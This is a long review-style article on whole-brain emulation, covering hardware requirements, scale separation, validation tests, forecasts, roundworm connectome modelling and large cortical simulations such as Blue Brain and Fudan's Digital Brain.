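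Memory may be a tighter limit. The most memory Zanichelli and colleagues found on a single GPU in 2025 was 288 gigabytes, and holding 8,000 terabytes would take about 28,000 such GPUs. They consider memory and the speed of communication between processors the main hardware problems in emulating mammalian brains.

Level 5 needs only slightly more memory than level 4, but far more calculation. All the machines in the November 2026 ranking together perform 1.957 × 10^19 calculations per second, about a five-hundredth of what level 5 requires. The level 5 estimate is also a thousand times Kurzweil's figure for uploading a person.

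The roadmap gave two dates for each level, one based on the trend in supercomputers and one on the slower trend in ordinary computers. They were 2019 and 2042 for level 4, 2033 and 2068 for level 5, and 2044 and 2087 for level 6. All assumed a budget of a million dollars, but the supercomputer trend started from Roadrunner, a national laboratory's machine that cost far more. Roadrunner performed 1.7 × 10^15 calculations per second in 2008, and the roadmap assumed a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years. That implies about 10^20 calculations per second in 2026, more than fifty times what LineShine achieves. The supercomputer-based dates for levels 5 and 6 now look too optimistic unless emulations can use the low-precision hardware that companies build for AI.

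### Scale separation

A model at any of these levels must summarise whatever is smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom call the condition that makes this possible scale separation. One way to write it is to let x be the full state of the brain and y = h(x) a coarser description, such as the voltages and synaptic strengths. Scale separation holds if there is a rule φ such that

y(t+1) ≈ φ(I, y(t))

for any inputs I, whatever the finer details of x, with errors no larger than the brain's own noise. Two brains that matched in the coarse description would then go on behaving alike even if their molecules were arranged differently.

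Digital computers can be simulated without modelling their small-scale physics. A program that emulates an old games console tracks the console's bits and ignores the electric currents in its chips, because small variations in current do not change a 0 into a 1. Similarly, physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without following every atom. In turbulent fluids, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a forecaster cannot get the large-scale flow right while leaving out the small-scale motion.

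Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles. The separation might occur at the synapse, in which case a model could replace the synapse's chemistry with a few numbers for its strength and recent use. Or it might occur at a finer scale, in which case a model would need the concentration of each chemical but not the position of each molecule. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which suggests that averaging over groups of neurons loses something important. This is evidence against level 3 but not level 4. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation would be infeasible if there were no separation at any practical level.

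The 2008 roadmap proposed experiments to determine which details an emulation needs. Researchers would model the same small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail and compare each model with the living tissue. If a coarse model matched the tissue as well as a finer one, the extra detail would be unnecessary. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the question as unresolved.

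There may be no clear cut-off for how much detail is enough. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that modellers often divide a neuron into thousands of compartments and then merge them to save computing time. The errors grow gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. If the whole brain is like this, builders will have to decide how much error to accept for the money they have. Emulation would still be possible, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a particular model counted as an emulation.

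### Chemistry inside the neuron

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum suspects that any separation lies too far down to be useful. In *Everything and More* (2022), he argues that much of psychology depends on chemistry that a wiring diagram omits. Antidepressants that act on serotonin change people's moods without rewiring their brains, testosterone affects aggression, and other drugs cause sleep or hallucinations. Chemicals called neuromodulators can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm, and in the roundworm they act on every neuron and synapse.

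He concludes that a copy without the brain's chemistry would be missing part of the mind, but that including the chemistry would require far more data and knowledge, so emulation would lose its main advantage over other routes to AI. If the copy must be accurate molecule by molecule, he thinks the project is hopeless for the foreseeable future.

This is a good argument against the view that a connectome is sufficient, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not hold that view in the roadmap. Their models at levels 5 and 6 include neuromodulators and other chemicals. Adding hormones might even take fairly little computation, because the body's chemistry involves only 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer. The roadmap does underestimate how hard it is to get the data. In a summary table, Sandberg and Bostrom rate undiscovered neuromodulators as very likely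 to matter but only a minor problem to implement. Elsewhere they call measuring the effects of neuromodulators "a sizeable challenge", which seems closer to the truth, given that more than 200 were already known.

Memory is a harder problem, because it may depend on more than changes at the synapses. Linssen and Koene note that making a memory last depends on producing and replacing proteins, which suggests that signalling networks inside the cell are involved. If part of the memory were stored in those molecules, a perfect map of the synapses would miss it. Builders might then need to emulate the brain at level 7 or 8, using a scanner that could record the state of each cell's proteins.

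Cells use proteins to build and maintain synapses, so the need for proteins does not show that memories are stored in them. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had temporarily stopped. This is good evidence that a person's identity does not depend on uninterrupted electrical activity, so a scan of dead tissue could in principle capture it, but it does not show whether memories are in the synapses or inside the cells. The roadmap's test of training an animal before scanning it would be more informative, since success would show that the scan had captured enough.

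The location of old memories matters less for AI. An emulated brain that could learn like a person would be useful even if it had lost everything the original knew, although it would still need the brain's learning rules.

Another of Mandelbaum's objections does apply to AI. On one theory of consciousness, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, feelings depend on the brain's particular biology, so a computer copy might have none. Mandelbaum suspects that desire requires feeling, and that an emulation without feelings would have no motivation to do anything. The last step is doubtful, because an emulation that reproduced the brain's causal workings would send the same commands to its virtual muscles as the original would, and so would act as if motivated whether or not it felt anything.

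### How to tell whether an emulation has worked

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of increasingly demanding goals. A complete scan or a database of parts is useful but does not count as an emulation. The easiest emulation to achieve is a functional one, which produces the right sort of basic activity, such as patterns of sleep or wakefulness. A species-generic emulation also behaves and learns as a typical member of the species would. An individual emulation resembles the original brain more closely than it resembles any other brain, and keeps most of the original's memories and skills.

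The 2008 roadmap also lists three goals that are harder to define or test: an emulation that could do a human job, one that was conscious, and one that was the original person. Human-level AI would require an emulation that works like a human brain in general, but not one that reproduces a particular person's brain.

Linssen and Koene simply assume that emulation will become possible, and ask how its makers should check their work. They suggest three kinds of test:

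- **Network activity:** Do neurons in the model fire at the right rates, with the right gaps between spikes and the right correlations with one another? Does the network respond to a stimulus as the brain did? These tests can also catch faults in the software. If the simulation advances in steps that are too long, for instance, neurons may fire together when they should not.
- **Cognition:** Can the emulation find its way through a maze, plan a sequence of moves or hold information in mind? In one standard memory test, the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter shown a set number of places earlier.
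- **Personal knowledge:** Does it remember particular events from the person's life, and has it kept their professional skills?

Tests of an emulation should check whether it matches the original, not whether it scores well, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene recommend testing soon after the emulation starts, because losing a biological body could change someone's personality and goals even if the copy were perfect.

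In their view, passing these tests would still be necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have not agreed on which tests to use or what score is enough. The cognitive and personal tests are also weak because they examine only outward behaviour, which a good imitation could match.

Existing benchmarks for animal models have a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, in which a model receives ten seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and predicts the next thirty for more than 70,000 neurons. The recordings have only one frame per second, too slow to show individual spikes, and a model might predict them well by learning statistical patterns. Another proposal, the embodied Turing test, checks whether a virtual animal's behavior is indistinguishable from a real one's. Zanichelli and colleagues want to combine such tests with interventions on individual neurons,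 where an imitation is most likely to fail because it has to predict the effects of changes that were not in its training data.

### When a human emulation might arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the roadmap into a forecast. A Monte Carlo model picks random values for uncertain quantities, calculates the result and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with these inputs:

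- the level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology (level 5) with a spread of about one level, which determines the computing power C;
- a hardware budget B between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely;
- a curve M(t) for how much computing power a dollar buys in year t, which he fitted to historical data and allowed to level off;
- a year S, within three decades of 2014, when serious work on scanning and interpreting whole brains begins.

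The hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B ≥ C. Scanning takes about ten years from S, give or take ten. Turning the scans into a working model also starts from S, but he gave it a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of thirty years. An emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The median date was 2064 in the scenarios where emulation arrived. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, while 2.4 percent came before 2040. Computers levelled off before they became powerful enough for emulation in a fifth of all scenarios.

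Hardware arrived last in 56 percent of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. But this ranking depends heavily on the data used for computer prices. When Sandberg used an older set, neuroscience became the most common bottleneck at 51 percent and hardware fell to 32 percent, although the median date moved only five years, to 2059. The proportion of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough rose from 20 to 51 percent.

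How much warning people would get depends on which obstacle is solved last. If it is hardware, researchers will probably emulate mice years before they can afford to emulate people. If it is neuroscience, the necessary computers may already be cheap when researchers solve the last problem. Thousands more human emulations could then follow the first very quickly, perhaps after a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress.

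Sandberg acknowledged that the forecast mostly combines his own guesses. The neuroscience estimate is the weakest because he could find no comparable project to help him judge how long that work would take. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution, so its dates don't account for the chance that emulation is impossible.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported that scientists thought emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish could take three to eight years. It said a human emulation was "likely a few decades away". That is compatible with Sandberg's median but hardly confirms it, since "a few decades" could mean almost any date from the 2040s to the 2070s.

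The fly and zebrafish dates are more useful because people will soon be able to check them. A successful fly emulation would show that researchers can turn a scan into a faithful working model, which is the part of Sandberg's forecast with the least evidence behind it. It would not show that the same methods work for mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer much of what the neurons do from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the effort could grow a lot.

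Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that powerful AI might greatly accelerate neuroscience, but Sandberg's later model has no input for that. His median date for whole-brain emulation, 2064, could be decades too late if human-level AI arrives well before then.

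## The roundworm, mapped since 1986 and still not emulated

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted researchers to begin with a very small nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious choice because it is transparent and about a millimetre long, and biologists had a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons 22 years before the roadmap came out.

John White and his colleagues in the biologist Sydney Brenner's research group published the roundworm's wiring diagram in 1986. They had tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they marked up printed electron micrographs with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project took 15 years and put its cost at about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million for the whole animal.

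Besides gap junctions, the map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles. White's group combined images from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, so no single worm had exactly this wiring. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that the map was also missing a lot of data on the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. Later teams filled in much of what was missing, and in 2019 Cook and colleagues published new maps of both sexes. Worms have the same neurons touching mostly the same neighbours, but up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms. Nobody yet knows how much this variation matters for a simulation.

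Even with better maps, biologists still do not know what many of the worm's neurons do, as Emmons (2024) noted in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*.

### What modellers could not get from the map

Because a connectome leaves out the signs and strengths of synapses, modellers often guess the sign from the neurotransmitter. This is risky in the worm because many neurons both excite and inhibit the same partner. For example, the neuron AFD has the molecules needed to inhibit the neuron AIY with glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also signals with peptides.

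Experimenters have traditionally measured a neuron's electrical properties by patch clamping, which involves attaching a fine electrode to a single cell. They can do this to about three neurons at once, and must first immobilise the worm and cut through its tough outer layer.

The graded voltages that most worm neurons use instead of spikes are also harder to model. An integrate-and-fire model can tolerate a small voltage error if it does not push the neuron across its threshold. For a graded neuron, a modeller needs to know how the output changes over the whole range of voltages. A few worm neurons do spike, so one type of model will not suit every cell.

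The worm's neurons also signal to each other with neuropeptides. Its genome encodes more than 300 of them and about 150 receptors for them, and by 2023 researchers had matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this second network, in which certain neurons act as hubs. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included it.

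### Switching on one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how the worm's neurons affect one another. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when calcium flows into them, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron for up to half a second and watched the other neurons in the head. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each.

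The 23,433 pairs of neurons tested, counting each direction separately, were 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Eleven percent of these effects were inhibitory. The true number of working connections is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict and left many pairs undecided.

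Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several connections apart. But a separate test for absence of effect found that a large fraction of the directly connected pairs had no effect on each other.

Signals can also travel through intermediate neurons, so synapse counts alone are not a fair comparison. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, taking the strengths from the connectome and estimating the signs from gene expression. They activated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted response of every other neuron, ΔV, with the measured one, ΔF. After scaling the predictions by the best-fitting constant m, they calculated how well the two agreed. The usual formula is:

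R² = 1 − Σ(ΔF − m·ΔV)² / Σ(ΔF − average ΔF)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the same average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based predictions scored below 0.

Wrong signs and strengths explained only part of this disagreement. When Randi and colleagues fitted the signs and strengths to their measurements, while allowing only connections in the connectome, the agreement improved but remained poor.

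They then repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing peptides and some other signalling molecules outside the synapses. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, one neuron responded to the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside the synapses. For example, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection, and those responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. Some peptide signals took less than a second, so modellers cannot treat them all as slow changes in the worm's general state.

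Randi and colleagues also recorded spontaneous activity in other worms to see which neurons tended to be active together. The atlas's measured responses predicted this best. Synapse counts predicted it poorly, and the wiring-based simulation did somewhat better than synapse counts.

The experiment had weaknesses. The engineered worms were sluggish, crawling at 0.02 millimetres per second instead of the normal 0.15, and Randi and colleagues immobilised them for the recordings. Some of the mismatch could also come from their simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties, though the RID result does not depend on a simulation. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* tries to reconcile the wiring with the measurements by fitting a different connectome-based model to recordings of stimulated neurons. Even if that works, the model's connection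 strengths come from the recordings, not the map.

### Virtual worms

Researchers were modelling the worm long before the atlas. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University published a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The team did not know the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, an essay on the history of these attempts, notes that later projects kept running into the same problem.

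The best-known project is OpenWorm, which grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. He and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student, assembled a loose group of volunteers and academics, and the project started in 2011. Sarma, Lee and colleagues describe the project's two main programs in *OpenWorm* (2018). One simulates neurons and muscles, and the other calculates how the muscles bend a virtual body in fluid or gel.

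OpenWorm's virtual worm can crawl, but in the 2018 version the modellers set the neurons' activity by hand, and the body sent no signals back to the neurons. The crawling therefore did not result from the wiring. Patch-clamp data existed for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels, so the team filled the gaps with data from similar channels in other species. OpenWorm's lasting contribution is probably its software and collected data, which other groups have built on.

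One of those groups made BAAIWorm, which the National Biomedical Imaging Center announced in December 2024 in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. In this model the virtual body and its surroundings do affect the neurons. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its makers checked five of the neurons against patch-clamp recordings and assigned properties to the others by type. They then adjusted the connections until the correlations in the neurons' activity roughly matched those in calcium recordings.

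In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that realistic movement is weak evidence of an accurate brain emulation by connecting the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They sent signals from the fly's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because only the artificial network learned. BAAIWorm is better grounded in biology, since its makers also compared its neural activity with recordings from real worms. But they fitted the values of its connections to those recordings, so the match does not show that the values are correct.

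Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, attempted something smaller. They wanted to explain how the worm switches between crawling forwards and backwards, so they simulated 15 neurons involved in the switch and fed them the recorded activity of 112 others. If x_i is the activity of neuron i, their model is:

τ · dx_i/dt = f_i(x_i) + β · Σ_j G_ij (x_j − x_i) + Σ_j S_ij · max(0, x_j)

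The function f_i tends to hold each neuron in either an active or a quiet state. The term with G describes gap junctions, which pull two neurons towards the same level of activity, and the term with S describes chemical synapses. Morrison and Young took G from the connectome and set S_ij to zero wherever the connectome had no synapse. They had to estimate the sign and size of every other entry in S from 22 datasets of recordings.

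The simulated neurons switched between the two states in the same seemingly random way as real ones. However, the model needs recorded activity as input, and the 15 neurons cannot influence the other 112 as they would in a worm. Morrison and Young also left out two types of neuron strongly linked to locomotion because the recordings did not include them.

Learning has received less attention. Worms remember the salt concentration they grew up in and later seek it out. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* (Hironaka and Sumi, 2025) reproduces this preference with a minimal circuit, but nobody has put such a memory into a faithful model of the entire nervous system.

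Other researchers leave out most of the biology and learn to predict activity from recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and colleagues, who in 2024 trained artificial networks on data from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, with each step lasting 0.7 seconds. For one type of network, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. If the length of a good prediction grows in proportion as the error shrinks, then reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, requires a ninefold improvement:

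log 9 / log 1.57 ≈ 4.9 doublings ≈ 30 times as much data

That would mean recording roughly 8,400 worms. The result would forecast neural activity rather than emulate the worm, since these networks did not model the senses or the body.

The newest work has not produced an emulation either. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Each experiment recorded only some of the neurons, so the model makes the simplifying assumption that they are independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. This is useful for prediction but reveals little about how the neurons work together. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (October 2026) describes simulations of small worm circuits on a brain-inspired computer chip, but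 an ordinary home computer can already run a worm simulation.

Real worms do far more than any of these models. They move to a preferred temperature, learn to avoid smells they associate with harm, and sleep while moulting. Males will leave food to look for a mate. Schons called the behaviour of OpenWorm and BAAIWorm "limited and often inaccurate", but also thought both models remarkable given the money available.

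### Missing information or missing effort

Some researchers conclude that a connectome is not enough. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on a digital brain, notes that scientists have the worm's complete wiring and still cannot reproduce its brain activity. He infers that the wiring does not contain enough information.

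The lack of a working emulation is weak evidence for this, because projects fail for many reasons. The atlas is much better evidence. Even when Randi and colleagues chose the best signs and strengths for the connections, the wiring predicted the responses poorly. They also found a cause of this mismatch that no map of synapses could reveal.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other animals. Peptides have only a short way to drift in a worm, and Randi and colleagues suggest that peptide signals may be slower or weaker in larger brains. Researchers have also predicted more from the fly's wiring than from the worm's. Even in the worm, the connectome has some use. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites experiments in which the most highly connected neurons helped explain patterns of activity across the brain, and inhibiting several of them disrupted those patterns.

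The alternative explanation is that hardly anyone has seriously tried. One of the few early attempts to collect the missing data was Nemaload, David Dalrymple's project at MIT, which planned to stimulate neurons in living worms many thousands of times. In 2011 Dalrymple expected to be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but abandoned the project in 2012. In 2021 Larson, OpenWorm's long-time leader, said the field needed its own version of the Allen Institute. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that the worm still had no focused research organisation, a type of institute for projects that need many specialists to work closely together. Many laboratories study the animal, but none has all the necessary skills, and they collect data from different worms in different formats.

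The amount of data is small. One of the larger sets of recordings from freely moving worms totals about 1,000 minutes from about 60 animals, with around 150 neurons recorded in each animal. No large dataset covers even 90 percent of the worm's neurons. Worms are cheap to keep and easy to modify genetically, and only four people wrote the paper on the atlas, so a larger team could probably collect much more data.

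Money alone might not have been enough in 2011, though. Asterisk attributes the early failures mainly to immature tools. Between 2013 and 2015, biologists developed the calcium indicators that Randi and colleagues used, and the colour-coding system that let them tell the neurons apart dates from 2021. More funding might have produced both sooner, but there is no way to check.

The two explanations are compatible. If the wiring diagram had been enough, a small group of volunteers might have emulated the worm from the 1986 map. It wasn't enough, so someone had to measure how the neurons affect one another, which took new tools and will take more people. The atlas of these effects came 37 years after the map, so a forecaster should not assume that an emulation will soon follow a connectome.

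In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* recommends recording activity, wiring and molecules in the same worms, because existing datasets come from different animals and are hard to combine. If a well-funded team did this work and its model still could not predict how a worm responds to new stimulation, lack of effort would no longer be a good explanation for the failure to emulate the worm.

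## Blue Brain and its successors: simulating a cortex before it is mapped

Worm researchers had a complete wiring diagram but lacked most of the other data they needed. The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched in 2005 at the Swiss university EPFL, started without a wiring diagram because nobody had mapped the synapses of a mammal's cortex. Markram's team also doubted that mapping alone would be enough to explain how the cortex works. They studied a sample of neurons, inferred statistical rules from it and used software to generate the rest of the circuit.

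### Building a circuit from a sample

The project's first major result was a model of a tiny piece of rat cortex that processes touch from the hind leg. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, built it in five steps:

1. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain from two-week-old rats. They could classify 2,052 of these by shape, and traced 1,009 in enough detail to make digital copies.
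2. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by layer and shape, or 207 types once they also considered electrical behaviour.
3. They made slightly altered versions of the digital copies, then placed about 31,000 neurons in a virtual block of 0.29 cubic millimetres. Each type was as common in each layer as they estimated it to be in real tissue.
4. The software identified places where one neuron's axon came close to another neuron's branches. It turned only some of these into synapses, so that the number of synapses along each axon, and between each connected pair, matched laboratory measurements.
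5. They gave each type of neuron and synapse electrical properties based on recordings, and added fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses.

The finished circuit had about 8 million connections between pairs of neurons, made up of 37 million synapses. On average, each traced neuron served as the template for about 30 in the model. A few rare types had no usable tracing, so the team used shapes from neighbouring layers.

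Markram and colleagues report that the simulated tissue reproduced a range of experiments they had not used to build it, without tuning it to fit. They also found that its activity could switch sharply between synchronized and more independent firing. This is fairly good evidence that researchers can get a circuit's typical behaviour right without a connectome. It does not show that the individual connections are right, and they could not match those of any real animal, because the sampled neurons came from many different rats.

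The project's later model covers a larger area of the same cortex, with about 4.2 million neurons. Software generated its wiring too. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's physiology.

### The Human Brain Project

Markram helped persuade the European Commission to fund a much larger effort, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a budget of about one billion euros over ten years. According to Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, supporters hoped that the first simulations of a human brain could be running by the end of the decade and would lead to diagnostic tests for autism and schizophrenia and treatments for depression and Alzheimer's disease. They also hoped that the brain's wiring plan would inspire brainlike computers and intelligent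 robots.

Many neuroscientists were unconvinced by Blue Brain's approach. According to Scientific American, critics argued that such detailed simulations would reveal no more about the brain than simpler ones, while using a great deal of computing power and money. Others criticised how the Human Brain Project was run. In March 2015 the project changed its leadership and its scientific programme.

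Comparing coarse and fine models of the same tissue, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, would test the scientific objection. Markram and colleagues replied that simpler models had failed to explain why the cortex has so many kinds of neurons and synapses.

When the project's funding ended in 2023, it had not built the detailed human brain simulation it set out to build. In *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, Feng (2023) writes that the plan quickly fell apart. He names The Virtual Brain, software that models the overall activity of each brain region with a set of equations, as one of the project's most successful results. He also reports very positive results from a trial of the software for treating epilepsy in French hospitals. Jianfeng Feng leads a rival project at Fudan University in Shanghai, so he is not a neutral judge of the European one. But if he is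 right about The Virtual Brain, one of the project's main medical successes did not require simulating individual neurons.

### From a mouse-sized network to a human-sized one

Meanwhile, other groups were building ever larger networks of simpler neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several of them. An early simulator simulated 8 million neurons, about as many as in a mouse's cortex, and a later version reached 1.6 billion. In 2013 a team used Japan's K computer to run a network of nearly two billion neurons, which took about 41 minutes to simulate for one second.

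The K computer team connected its neurons at random because it wanted to test the computer rather than learn about the brain. Its leader, Markus Diesmann, estimated that the network was 1 percent of the size of the brain's. In Dice Insights' *Supercomputer Launches Worlds Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013), he predicted that machines capable of 10^18 calculations per second would be able to simulate a whole brain down to its synapses, and hoped they would be available within ten years. His forecast was nearly right about size. In September 2026, the *CerebroSim* run on LineShine reached the size of a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons.

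Two other recent simulations show how differently researchers can spend a large amount of computing power.

| | Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | Fudan's Digital Brain (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9 to 10 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion |
| Detail per neuron | Hundreds of compartments | A single integrate-and-fire point |
| Time to simulate one second | Up to 32 seconds | 65 to 119 seconds |
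| Source of the wiring | Databases of mouse cell types and of connections between regions | Mainly MRI scans of one person |
| Comparison with a living brain | None in the team's announcement | Functional MRI of the same person |

The Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions built the mouse model, which covers 86 regions of the cortex and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute supplied the data on cells and connections, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that even far smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. He presented the result as a test of technical feasibility and stressed that getting a simulation to run does not make it accurate or complete. The model lacked learning,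 the effects of neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in December 2024) describes the Fudan model. The model is based on MRI scans of Feng's brain, which divide it into small blocks called voxels. Voxels with more grey matter have more neurons in the model. The probability of a connection between any two voxels comes from a type of scan that follows the brain's long fibres but does not show which way signals travel along them. An average voxel in the model's cortex contains about 830,000 neurons, so the scans do not show which neurons within it connect to which.

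Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI scans of a real brain, which track changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. With the subject at rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the team had adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses to fit those same signals, so the high correlation mostly shows that the fitting worked.

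In a second, more demanding comparison, the subject looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were, over 30 trials. Lu and colleagues adjusted the input to one visual area until its activity matched the scans, then left everything else in the model as it had been at rest and let the signals spread. The correlation averaged 0.53 across the brain but only 0.35 in the brainstem. This suggests that the large-scale wiring partly reflects how activity travels.

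Agreement with the scans is much weaker evidence about individual neurons. The scanner took one reading every 0.8 seconds, and many different patterns of spikes would produce the same reading. Lu and colleagues fitted a network of only 200 million neurons and found that much larger networks with the same statistics gave very similar signals. In a related study, *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that agreement with the scans improved as they enlarged a model to 20 billion neurons. They accept that some of the improvement may come from averaging over more neurons, which cancels out random noise.

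### Why the right number of neurons is not enough

All these models have connections that follow measured averages but do not copy any particular brain. A very simple generator would decide separately for each pair of neurons whether neuron j connects to neuron i:

A_ij = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0

Here p depends on the types of the two neurons and the distance between them. Blue Brain's method is more sophisticated because it uses the neurons' shapes, but it also produces a new circuit for each set of random choices. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* analysed seven circuits generated from the same recipe.

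The 2015 circuit has about 8 million of nearly a billion possible connections, or roughly one in 120. If the software had placed them entirely at random, a second version would have repeated only about one in 120 of the first version's connections. The software's actual rules make some connections more likely than others, so the overlap would be greater, but many individual connections would still differ.

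Memories and skills probably depend on those particulars. A rat that has learned its way through a maze and a rat that has not might have the same types of neurons, density of synapses and average connection strengths. A generator that uses only these statistics would produce the same range of circuits for both rats, and none would contain the learned route.

CerebroSim takes this approach further by not storing most of its synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, the program recalculates its connections from a random seed, a starting number that always produces the same results. The memory each process needs then grows with αN instead of αN + E, where N is the number of neurons in the whole model, α is the small fraction of them that connect to neurons handled by that process, and E is the number of synapses there. This shortcut is possible only because the synapses don't encode any real person's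 experiences, since engineers could not regenerate a real person's connectome from a seed and a few statistics.

A simulated brain without memories could still be useful for AI if it could learn, since babies also start with very few memories. However, neither the Fugaku model nor the Fudan model includes learning. CerebroSim's makers also left it out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set the learning rules for a whole brain, so their model produces activity but cannot acquire a skill from experience.

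Feng is more optimistic. He argues that today's AI imitates only parts of the brain, such as the visual pathway that recognises objects, and that the brain works properly only as a whole, so he is confident that simulating all of it at the level of cells will lead to human-level AI. Even if intelligence does need the whole brain, a network with the brain's size and average wiring may not be intelligent. In the picture test, Lu and colleagues gave the Fudan model visual input worked out from the subject's brain scans, not the pictures themselves. They then used a formula trained on the subject's real brain activity to turn the model's activity into ratings. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, which is interesting for neuroscience but is not evidence that the model could judge a picture by itself.

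### Brain simulations as research instruments

Researchers have always defended these models more modestly, as tools that are worth building if neuroscientists can learn from them, even if they don't copy a brain. In 2007 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha called cortical simulators "the linear accelerators of neuroscience" in a post on his website.

Generated wiring may be adequate for Blue Brain's model of touch, because the question is about the average behaviour of large groups of neurons. When something flicks a rat's whisker, electrodes outside the brain pick up a combined signal from a huge number of neurons, and the signal alone does not reveal which of them produced it. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* investigates this with a simulated piece of cortex containing about 210,000 neurons. In the simulation, the firing of the main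 groups of neurons closely matches recordings from living animals.

Simulations also allow experiments that nobody could ethically perform on a person. In their 2024 study, Lu and colleagues cut the model's connections from the first visual area of the cortex to the two main visual pathways. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the model's correlation with the subject's scans fell from 0.493 to 0.408. Cutting connections to movement areas made little difference. The result is plausible, but it shows only that the damaged model matched a healthy brain less well. To test whether the model predicts the effects of real damage, researchers would have to compare it with patients who have similar injuries.

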